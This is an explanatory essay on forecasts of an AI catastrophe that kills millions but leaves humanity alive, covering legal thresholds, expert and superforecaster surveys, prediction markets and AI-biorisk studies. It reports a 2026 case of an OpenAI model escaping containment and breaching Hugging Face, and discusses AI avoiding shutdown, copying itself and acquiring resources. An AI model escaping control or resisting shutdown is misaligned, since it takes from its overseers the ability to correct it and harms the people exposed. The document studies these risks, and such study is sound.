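# Will AI cause a catastrophe that kills millions without ending humanity?

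## What counts as an AI catastrophe, and what probabilities have been given?

A non-extinction AI catastrophe is an event that artificial intelligence (AI) causes or makes possible, that kills at least a million people, and that leaves humanity alive. None has happened so far. Other causes have killed that many people several times since 1914. Each world war killed more than ten million people, and at least four pandemics, including COVID-19 and HIV/AIDS, killed over a million each. The threshold is still high enough to exclude the Rwandan genocide of 1994, which killed about 800,000 people.

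Much of the public argument about AI concerns the end of humanity rather than a catastrophe with survivors. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gives its headline figure for existential risk, a term that usually covers extinction and other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Neither number is an estimate of the chance that AI kills millions without ending humanity. A person could consistently think extinction likely and a smaller catastrophe unlikely if they believe that an AI able to kill a hundred million people for its own ends would not stop there. Someone else could rule out extinction and still expect an AI-assisted plague.

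### Ways AI could be the cause

In misuse, a person or group uses AI to cause harm deliberately, for instance to design a pathogen or shut down a power grid. In military use, a state does the killing, perhaps lawfully, and AI might pick the targets, fly the weapons or speed up a decision to launch. In an accident, a system that people rely on fails without anyone intending harm. AI might also act against its operators' wishes, which researchers call loss of control. In a small case that made the news in 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios's *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*.

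An early version of this list came from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside named malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. Their race heading covers both military competition and companies that cut corners on safety to beat rivals, though cutting corners is more a cause of disaster than a kind of disaster. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has six headings: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, environmental risk, geopolitical risk, sudden loss of control and gradual loss of control.

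The causes of a catastrophe can overlap, and forecasters treat the overlaps differently. Samotsvety, a group with a strong record in forecasting competitions, let one event count under several headings, so an AI-invented biological weapon used in a third world war would count toward AI, biological weapons and the war. On Manifold, a prediction market that runs mostly on play money, the question *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* excludes deaths caused by an AI correctly following an authorized person's orders. A war between armies of autonomous weapons might therefore count fully toward Samotsvety's AI forecast but not toward Manifold's.

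### From 50 deaths to 800 million

The death tolls used as thresholds differ by a factor of 16 million. The lowest comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. LEAP's ninth wave, summarized in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, included a question about an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. It also included a question with the threshold most common in long-range forecasting, the death of more than a tenth of humanity (roughly 800 million people) within five years. Samotsvety asked about a million deaths in a single year, and *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* used 100,000 deaths for its question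 on human-caused epidemics.

Legislators have set their thresholds near the bottom of this range. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required large AI developers to guard against "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from an AI acting with little human oversight in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. The bill did not specify a number for mass casualties.

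Its successor, SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (one of the largest AI models) will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful federal government activity, including much military use.

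Supporters of SB 1047, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called it the bare minimum for a technology with such severe risks. Opponents such as Representative Zoe Lofgren replied that it put hypothetical disasters ahead of harms people already suffer, such as discrimination and deepfakes. Newsom objected to its focus on the largest models, arguing that small, specialized ones might be just as dangerous.

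Most of these definitions can be met by either deaths or financial losses, but the ratio between the two thresholds varies enormously. Dividing the dollar threshold by the death threshold gives $2 billion per death for LEAP's smaller question and $20 million for SB 53. The Manifold question *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?* works out at $10 million. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a catastrophic level that starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. An incident will nearly always reach the dollar threshold first under the survey's definition, but will probably reach the death threshold first under LEAP's, since one airliner crash can kill more than 50 people.

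### The main forecasts

Metaculus is a website that combines probabilities posted by volunteers into a crowd forecast. The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) takes the median of forecasts from four leading AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it with *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). In the table, "10% of humanity" means that share of people dying within five years.

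| Date | Forecasters | Threshold | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts, slow AI progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts, rapid AI progress | same | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |
| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts, no scenario given | same | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
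| September 2026 | Four AI models (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.47% / 6% / 12.3% |
| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts / superforecasters / public | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 2050 | 62% / 70% / 35% |
| Late 2025 | 272 experts (Saeri and colleagues) | A million deaths, $100 billion or comparable harm | 2030 | 10% or more for 18 of 24 risks |
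| 2025–2026 | Metaculus, three medians multiplied | Population falls by 10% to 95% because of AI | 2100 | about 6% |
| 2024 | Six forecasters (Samotsvety) | Over a million deaths in one year | Ten years | 9.7% |
| 2025 | Manifold, nine traders | Ten million deaths | 2040 | 18% |

In LEAP's slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in its rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median risk is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one for 2050 and 2100, and about twelve times as high for 2030. The forecasts made without a scenario are closer to the slow set, which suggests that the typical expert in mid-2026 did not expect rapid progress. For readers who do expect it, the higher set is more relevant. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size from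 any cause by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Under slow progress, AI's share of the risk was roughly 30%.

The AI models' forecasts for 2050 and 2100 are two to three times as high as the experts'. They deserve some attention because a model matched superforecasters on the institute's accuracy test in July 2026. But a test can only score questions that have already resolved, and skill at those may not carry over to forecasts for 2100. The models' forecasts for 2050 also vary widely, from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). And the forecasts aren't independent evidence, since the models learned from text that includes people's published forecasts.

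Superforecasters thought the smaller event was more likely than experts did. The reverse was true at the 10% threshold in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which Hadshar describes. There, the superforecasters' median was about 2% by 2100, and the experts' was 12%. Both LEAP groups thought that if the smaller event happens by 2050, there is an even chance that it happens by 2035, which implies roughly a one-in-three chance by 2035. The causes they named most often were AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They named transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often. Few of these would have to kill more than hundreds of people, so the 62% and 70% forecasts are little evidence about the chance of a catastrophe that kills millions.

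### When "catastrophic" does not mean deaths

Saeri, at MIT, and colleagues there and at the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts, and the resulting figures are easy to misread. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings and reasons, see the other answers anonymously, and can revise their own over several rounds. Under business as usual, the panel's mean probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%), about 21% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, and 18% for the centralization of power. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%. Axios reported the top result as a one-in-five chance that, by 2030, AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm on a scale "that could kill millions".

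The experts divided their probability among five levels of severity. A million deaths would reach the top level, but so would $100 billion in losses or an intangible harm such as global democratic collapse. Nobody asked the experts for a separate probability of a million deaths. MIT's summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists ten areas of harm for them to consider, including financial loss, democratic norms and privacy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on one kind of harm, and that the levels may not be equivalent across kinds. Authoritarian lock-in, for example, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

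The probabilities given for the 18 risks are implausibly high if a catastrophe has to kill a million people. If each risk independently had a 10% chance of doing so by 2030, the chance of at least one such disaster would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The risks overlap, so the true total would be lower, but LEAP's experts put the chance of an event with 50 deaths at only 62%, even by 2050. The probabilities make far more sense if much of the harm counted was financial or political. Two of the five risks that stay above 10% even with safeguards are environmental harm and "inequality & unemployment", and neither seems likely to kill a million people by 2030.

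Annual cybercrime losses could also come close to $100 billion. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, and LEAP's experts see a one-in-four chance that they reach $93 billion or more by 2031 if AI progresses rapidly. Those losses would come from ordinary fraud and extortion over a year, possibly without any deaths. The study is useful for ranking risks, but it gives no probability for a million deaths.

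Wording also affects the probabilities on Manifold. In early 2025 its traders gave 32% to an AI disaster before 2030 with a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. In another market, *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?*, the probability for 2030 was 3%. The second market doesn't count financial damage, and it requires AI behavior that the operators could not reasonably have predicted, which excludes most misuse. The word "damage" is also ambiguous. Technology shares lost about $1 trillion in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap model alarmed investors, and the first market's rules did not expressly exclude such a loss.

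A second weakness of the prices is that very few people trade in these markets. The rogue-AI market had eight traders, and its shares add to 15% for dates up to 2040 and 36% for dates up to 2050. The market on ten million deaths before 2040 had nine traders and stood at 18%, so a disaster ten times as deadly was priced as more likely. The two definitions differ slightly, but a busier market would probably have removed this inconsistency. The trader scrooge mcduck complains in *scrooge mcduck's shortform* that markets on extinction work more like opinion polls, because people who bet on it cannot collect if they are right. A market on a million deaths avoids that problem because nearly all the winners would survive, but traders must still tie up their stakes for decades.

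### Combining forecasts

No Metaculus question in this group asks directly about an AI catastrophe with survivors, but three of them can be chained together. The first is Tamay's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), which asks about a fall of that size within any five years. It stood at 35% in late 2025, up from about 30% a year earlier. Given such a catastrophe, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* had the chance that AI is the cause at 25% in June 2026. Given an AI catastrophe, the crowd put the chance that it wipes out 95% of humanity or more at 30%, which leaves 70% for one that stops short. So:

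0.35 × 0.25 × 0.70 ≈ 0.06

That is about 6%. The probability of near-extinction is 0.35 × 0.25 × 0.30, or 2.6%. This is fairly close to the 2% that a smaller crowd gave when *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) asked about near-extinction.

Multiplying the probabilities would be exact for one consistent person. For crowds it is approximate, because somewhat different people answered each question at different dates, and because the product of three medians need not be the median of everyone's products. The medians also hide wide disagreement. Metaculus has at various times displayed ranges of 10% to 60% for Tamay's question about any catastrophe, 10% to 67% for AI as the cause, and 13% to 86% for near-extinction. Someone at the top of all three ranges would get 5.6% for a catastrophe with survivors, slightly less than the crowd's figure, but 34%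 for near-extinction, much more than the crowd's. Someone at the bottom of all three would get 0.9% for a catastrophe with survivors.

The medians also change over time. Around October 2024, the median on Tamay's near-extinction question was 68%, with 226 forecasters. It was 45% by the time 241 people had answered, and has since fallen to 30%. With the 2024 values for all three questions, the chain gives 3.6% for a catastrophe with survivors, compared with 6% now, even though the total for AI catastrophes of any kind was higher then (11%, against just under 9% now). The chain also leaves out catastrophes that kill between one million and about 800 million people, so 6% is too low for the event defined at the start if the forecasters are otherwise right.

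Samotsvety's forecast has the threshold that best fits this question. In 2024, six of its members gave their probability that AI would directly kill more than a million people within a single year during the following ten years: 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The plain average is 17%, but the group used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 9.7%. In this method, each probability p is converted to odds of p/(1 − p), so 1% becomes 0.0101 and 40% becomes 0.667. The sixth root of the product of the six odds is 0.108, which converts back to a probability of 0.108/1.108, or 9.7%.

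The geometric average is more sensitive to very low estimates than the plain average. If the most sceptical member had said 0.1% instead of 1%, the plain average would hardly have changed, while the geometric average would have fallen from 9.7% to 6.8%. That sensitivity is appropriate if the sceptic has good grounds for such a precise estimate. The plain average suits a reader who thinks any one of the six might be correct and has no idea which. Because the estimates range from 1% to 40%, it matters more whose estimate a reader believes than which average they use.

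Two members' comments show how they probably reached their numbers. One wavered between 0.2% and 20%, which have a geometric mean of 2%. Another gave a 40% chance of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within ten years, with a 70% chance of a million deaths if it came and 20% if it did not. Combining these gives 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%. For the 70%, this member assumed that AI-powered wars count, but was unsure how the AI and war questions should overlap. The group put war in general at 23%. Extinction would also count as more than a million deaths, so the 9.7% includes some chance of extinction, which nobody separated out.

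## Why do superforecasters and AI experts disagree?

Even Samotsvety's six forecasters, who work together, gave very different estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute set up the XPT partly to find out whether people who disagree this much can persuade one another. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast the dangers from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, argued in teams and competed for prizes, but few changed their minds.

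### How the tournament worked

The participants were almost certainly 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts, meaning specialists in one of the risks. Published accounts conflict on the split. Hadshar gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, which would be impossible with only 80. Only about 30 of the experts specialized in AI, and the tournament's figures for AI experts come only from them.

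Participants first forecast alone, then in teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts. The organizers next merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and finally showed each team the other teams' forecasts. There were 59 questions, and people typically spent dozens of hours on them, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash. Ezra Karger, one of the organizers, describes the process in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024).

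Accuracy was harder to reward, because some forecasts ran to 2100 and participants couldn't wait that long to be paid. For dates after 2030, the organizers used reciprocal scoring. Each person gave a forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and closer predictions earned higher scores. Tetlock (2022) had recommended this method in *Improving judgments of existential risk* for questions that are hard to score in the usual way. The hope is that someone who can predict what other informed people think has understood their evidence.

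| Median forecast | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Subtracting each group's estimate for extinction from its estimate for catastrophe gives a rough probability of an AI catastrophe with survivors by 2100, which is 9% for the experts and 1.75% for the superforecasters. Both groups apparently thought that most AI catastrophes would stop short of extinction. The experts' estimate is about five times the superforecasters', compared with eight times for extinction, so the groups are closer in relative terms, although the gap in percentage points is larger.

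The subtraction is rough because the difference between two medians can differ from the median of the individual differences. Suppose three experts give 5%, 12% and 30% for a catastrophe, and 4%, 1% and 3% for extinction. The medians are 12% and 3%, a difference of 9 points. But the experts' individual differences are 1, 11 and 27 points, with a median of 11. The 9% also includes outcomes in which only a few tens of thousands of people survive.

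People with high reciprocal scores saw less risk. The top fifth of AI experts gave a median of 3% for a catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all AI experts, and the top fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 1.82%. This is some reason to lower the 12% estimate, but the top fifth of experts was only five people. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may already have known. And because the scores are based on what other people believe, they wouldn't show whether most of those people were wrong.

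### What they argued about

One dispute was whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time to cause such a catastrophe. Sceptics doubted that making models larger would keep improving them, and pointed to a long record of overoptimistic predictions about AI. Their opponents replied that AI had recently progressed faster than experts expected. The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. AGI here meant roughly AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labor entirely.

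In the same survey, most of the disagreement is about what happens once AGI exists, rather than when it arrives. Superforecasters who answered raised their forecast of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% if they assumed AGI by 2070, and AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' forecast was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and still six times theirs afterwards.

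The two sides also disagreed about how an AI could kill so many people. Sceptics stressed how hard it would be to reach everyone. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara, and another that an AI at war with humanity would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than to exterminate every raccoon. These are good arguments against extinction, but they hardly apply to a catastrophe with survivors, since a million deaths would be about one person in 8,000. The sceptics' better argument, at the 10% threshold, was that designing, making and spreading a pathogen that deadly would take a great deal of laboratory work as well as intelligence. The other side listed engineered diseases, nuclear war and control of supply chains as possible means. One team added that fairly narrow AI might be enough if militaries, power grids or food systems came to depend on it.

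They also disagreed about whether society would prevent the worst outcomes. The less worried expected regulators to act and institutions to keep AI away from critical systems. The more worried thought AI would be too efficient for institutions to refuse, and that safety research was falling behind.

### Why so few minds changed

The two groups' estimates of the risk of extinction converged somewhat. The AI experts' estimate fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger is wary of crediting the debate, since news during those months may have reassured the experts.

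The choice of participants probably pushed the groups apart. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. These figures come from the tournament report, which a reader quotes in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Another reader notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. But selection may also have narrowed the gap. Karger says that three superforecasters declined to join because they thought the risks were not real, and that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce them. A broader panel of experts might well have given an estimate below 12%, as LEAP's panel later did with 5%. Selection cannot explain why those who took part still disagreed after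 months of discussion.

Another possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency to give estimates close to a number one has just seen. When the organizers surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the median estimate of extinction risk by a factor of a million. The tournament's briefing on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%, and some experts openly based their forecasts on figures from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Superforecasters objected that these figures were one philosopher's opinion. Anchoring might explain why so many forecasts were in the low single digits. But the superforecasters had the same briefing and gave far lower forecasts, so anchoring explains the gap only if experts are much more susceptible to it. The experts also didn't inflate every small probability, since both groups put the risk of extinction from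 natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%.

The organizers, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely when no result could soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

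This explanation fits the data, but so does a more innocent one. Someone who expects exponential progress will agree with a sceptic about next year and disagree wildly about 2100, because their projections start close together and then diverge. Karger makes much the same point in the interview. A distant deadline also protects sceptics from embarrassment as much as it protects pessimists, so the first explanation gives no reason to prefer the lower forecasts.

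### The search for a decisive question

Perhaps the sceptics didn't know the arguments, since even many AI experts don't. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. This is the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown.

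Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this explanation in a follow-up to the tournament, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, they brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts concerned about AI. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours reading, forecasting and talking to the other side, and the concerned group spent 31. By the end, each group could summarize the other's case well. The median sceptic's probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 (extinction or a collapse lasting a million years) rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Half of those in the concerned group who lowered their forecasts credited the growing attention of governments and the public to AI rather than anything the sceptics had told them.

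So not knowing the arguments isn't the main cause of the disagreement, at least among people willing to spend weeks on them. Rosenberg and colleagues' second hypothesis was that the groups disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030. They looked for cruxes, questions about events in that period whose answers would change a person's estimate of the long-term risk. Participants forecast how likely each event was and what their estimate would be if it happened.

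The most useful question for bringing the groups closer together was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

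Arithmetic explains part of that disappointing result. A consistent forecast already equals the average of the forecasts the person would make after learning each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. So someone at 0.1% can expect at most a one-in-ten chance of moving to 1% or higher. The sceptics gave the METR finding about a 1% chance and said it would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1%. That would be a tenfold increase, but they thought the finding so unlikely that it adds very little to the average size of the change they should expect.

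In 2026 a model escaped containment and breached Hugging Face. This is closer to the evidence the sceptics wanted than any theoretical argument was, but it does not meet the crux, which also requires a model to copy itself and avoid shutdown.

The two sides also trusted different kinds of argument. Concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical reasoning with several steps, while sceptics saw each extra step as another chance for the story to fail. Yet each side thought the other was relying on a long chain. Sceptics said many things must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants said many things must go right for it to survive. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary plausibly suggests that anyone who predicts a break with history has to argue from theory, because the historical record supports the other side. Worrying about AI might therefore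 lead people to favor theory, rather than the other way round.

The most useful result for catastrophes with survivors is the forecast of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 32%. The gap is still huge, but the ratio is 32 to 1, compared with about 170 to 1 for existential catastrophe. The sceptics' doubts were therefore partly about whether AI would kill everyone.

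Their remaining doubts were largely about speed. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a set of bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a steep fall in well-being. These totals are similar, but people could reach them by expecting misery rather than deaths.

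Public arguments about AI follow a similar pattern. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Opponents disagreed about what would happen and what would cause what, but rarely about present facts. For example, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects countermeasures to keep up with each new danger, while Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could be irreversible.

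### How the early forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 tournament questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. The worst miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The superforecasters' median forecast had been 2035, and the experts' 2030.

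Over all the questions, however, the groups were about equally accurate, partly because superforecasters did better on climate technology. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Expecting slow change made forecasts less accurate for AI but more accurate for carbon capture. Individual forecasts from both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended current trends.

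The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so the results don't show that pessimists or sceptics are better forecasters in general. They do count against one of the superforecasters' arguments, that AI catastrophe is unlikely because powerful AI is far off. People who believed this have now been wrong about AI several times in the same direction, although four related measures are a small sample.

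Progress since then makes the superforecasters' 13% chance of AGI by 2070 look much too low. In November 2026, 16 months after the olympiad result, a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. When the superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, their extinction forecast was 4.4 times as high. If the same factor applied at the 10% threshold, their 2.13% forecast would become about 9%, not far below the experts' original 12%. The true factor is probably smaller, because less advanced AI could also contribute to a catastrophe that leaves survivors.

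Faster AI progress doesn't weaken the sceptics' other arguments. A proof in number theory is not evidence that an AI would want to harm people, that anyone could turn its designs into a working weapon, or that governments would fail to respond. The experts also put the risk at 12% when they expected advanced AI in 2046, so its earlier arrival would surprise them less than the superforecasters.

### The case for AI as a normal technology

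Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest current sceptical argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI is improving quickly but deny that this will transform the world quickly. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change manufacturing because factories had to be reorganized around it. Inventing a method, building products from it and getting people to rely on those products are separate stages, and the last is slowest where mistakes are deadly. That leaves time to notice failures and add ordinary protections such as audits, limits on what a system can access, and automatic shut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that intelligence alone does not give a system power, and that defenders will have AI too.

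Many of the superforecasters already thought along these lines in 2022. They gave a 2% to 3% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while AI experts gave 25%. The two groups disagreed far less about when advanced AI would arrive. The olympiad and the Riemann hypothesis don't count against this version of scepticism, because it never depended on AI being bad at mathematics. One of its few testable predictions is that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. A model had matched superforecasters by July 2026, so we may soon find out whether that prediction is right.

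Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon run hospitals or power stations unsupervised, and so to expect fewer deaths from accidents. It is much less reassuring about misuse, because a terrorist group needs only one capable model and the means to act on its advice, not a regulator's approval or a reorganized economy. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the way to stop such attacks is with defenses outside the model, such as better cybersecurity or public health. But hospitals, utilities and governments would have to build those defenses, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves count these institutions among the slowest to adopt anything new. Their analysis also excludes military AI, and rival armed forces may be the institutions least willing to wait until a system is safe.

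## Could AI help someone cause an epidemic that kills millions?

AI researchers and company heads discuss biological misuse more than any other kind, mainly because a contagious disease, unlike a bomb, can spread to people on other continents. A small group could therefore, in principle, kill millions. Very few people have both the skill and the desire to do this. If AI taught the skill to many more people, a few of them might have the desire. AI might also help skilled people, such as scientists in a state weapons program, make something worse than they could alone.

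### What experts expected in 2025

The largest survey on this question is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median answer was 0.3%. They also gave estimates assuming that AI had gained particular abilities by early 2026, and for several of these abilities the median was 1.5%. The generalists gave similar answers, although superforecasters and experts disagree widely about AI in general.

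One of the imagined abilities was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Most respondents expected AI to reach this level after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The yearly risk may now be lower than 1.5%, because people who expect AI to match virologists in the 2030s probably picture a much more capable AI when told that it has happened by 2026. If a more limited model passes the test, passing means less than they assumed. A second survey also casts doubt on the 1.5% figure. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people how likely a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was in 2028. They answered after o3's result, and the median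 was again 0.3%. The respondents were a different group, and some may not have heard about o3, but if expert estimates had risen fivefold, the survey would probably have shown it.

In the first survey, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus. That estimate fell back to 0.4% if companies kept their leading models closed and hard to trick into giving dangerous help, and if the law made sellers of synthetic DNA check their customers and orders. As of late 2026, these safeguards are only partly in place. Anyone can download and modify open models, and the best of them are only some months behind the leading closed ones. The 0.4% is therefore an estimate of the risk with good safeguards, and the risk with existing ones may be higher.

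### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do practical laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on tasks that stand in for parts of the process of making a virus. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to use.

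Four people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five people without it (6.6%). AI did seem to help people get further before they failed, since the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an exploratory analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.6, so AI might have made no difference or might have more than doubled the success rate. So few people finished that even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

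Parry and colleagues had collected predictions before the results came out.

| Median prediction of how many would complete the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard laboratory work is for a beginner. The superforecasters came closest, but they too expected AI to double the success rate. The groups were small, so the differences between them could be partly due to chance.

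The surprise had little effect on forecasts of an actual outbreak. Of the 65 people who answered a second time, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. I think that small change is about right, because the forecast also covers laboratory accidents, state programs and skilled attackers, and a trial with novices provides little evidence about those. The respondents expected a more alarming result to have a limited effect too, with their median rising to 0.7% if a repeat in 2026 found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

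They didn't expect such a result. Their median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the study were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with newer models by early December 2026, but there is some reason to think these predictions are too low. Researchers from the nonprofit SecureBio and the think tank RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes.

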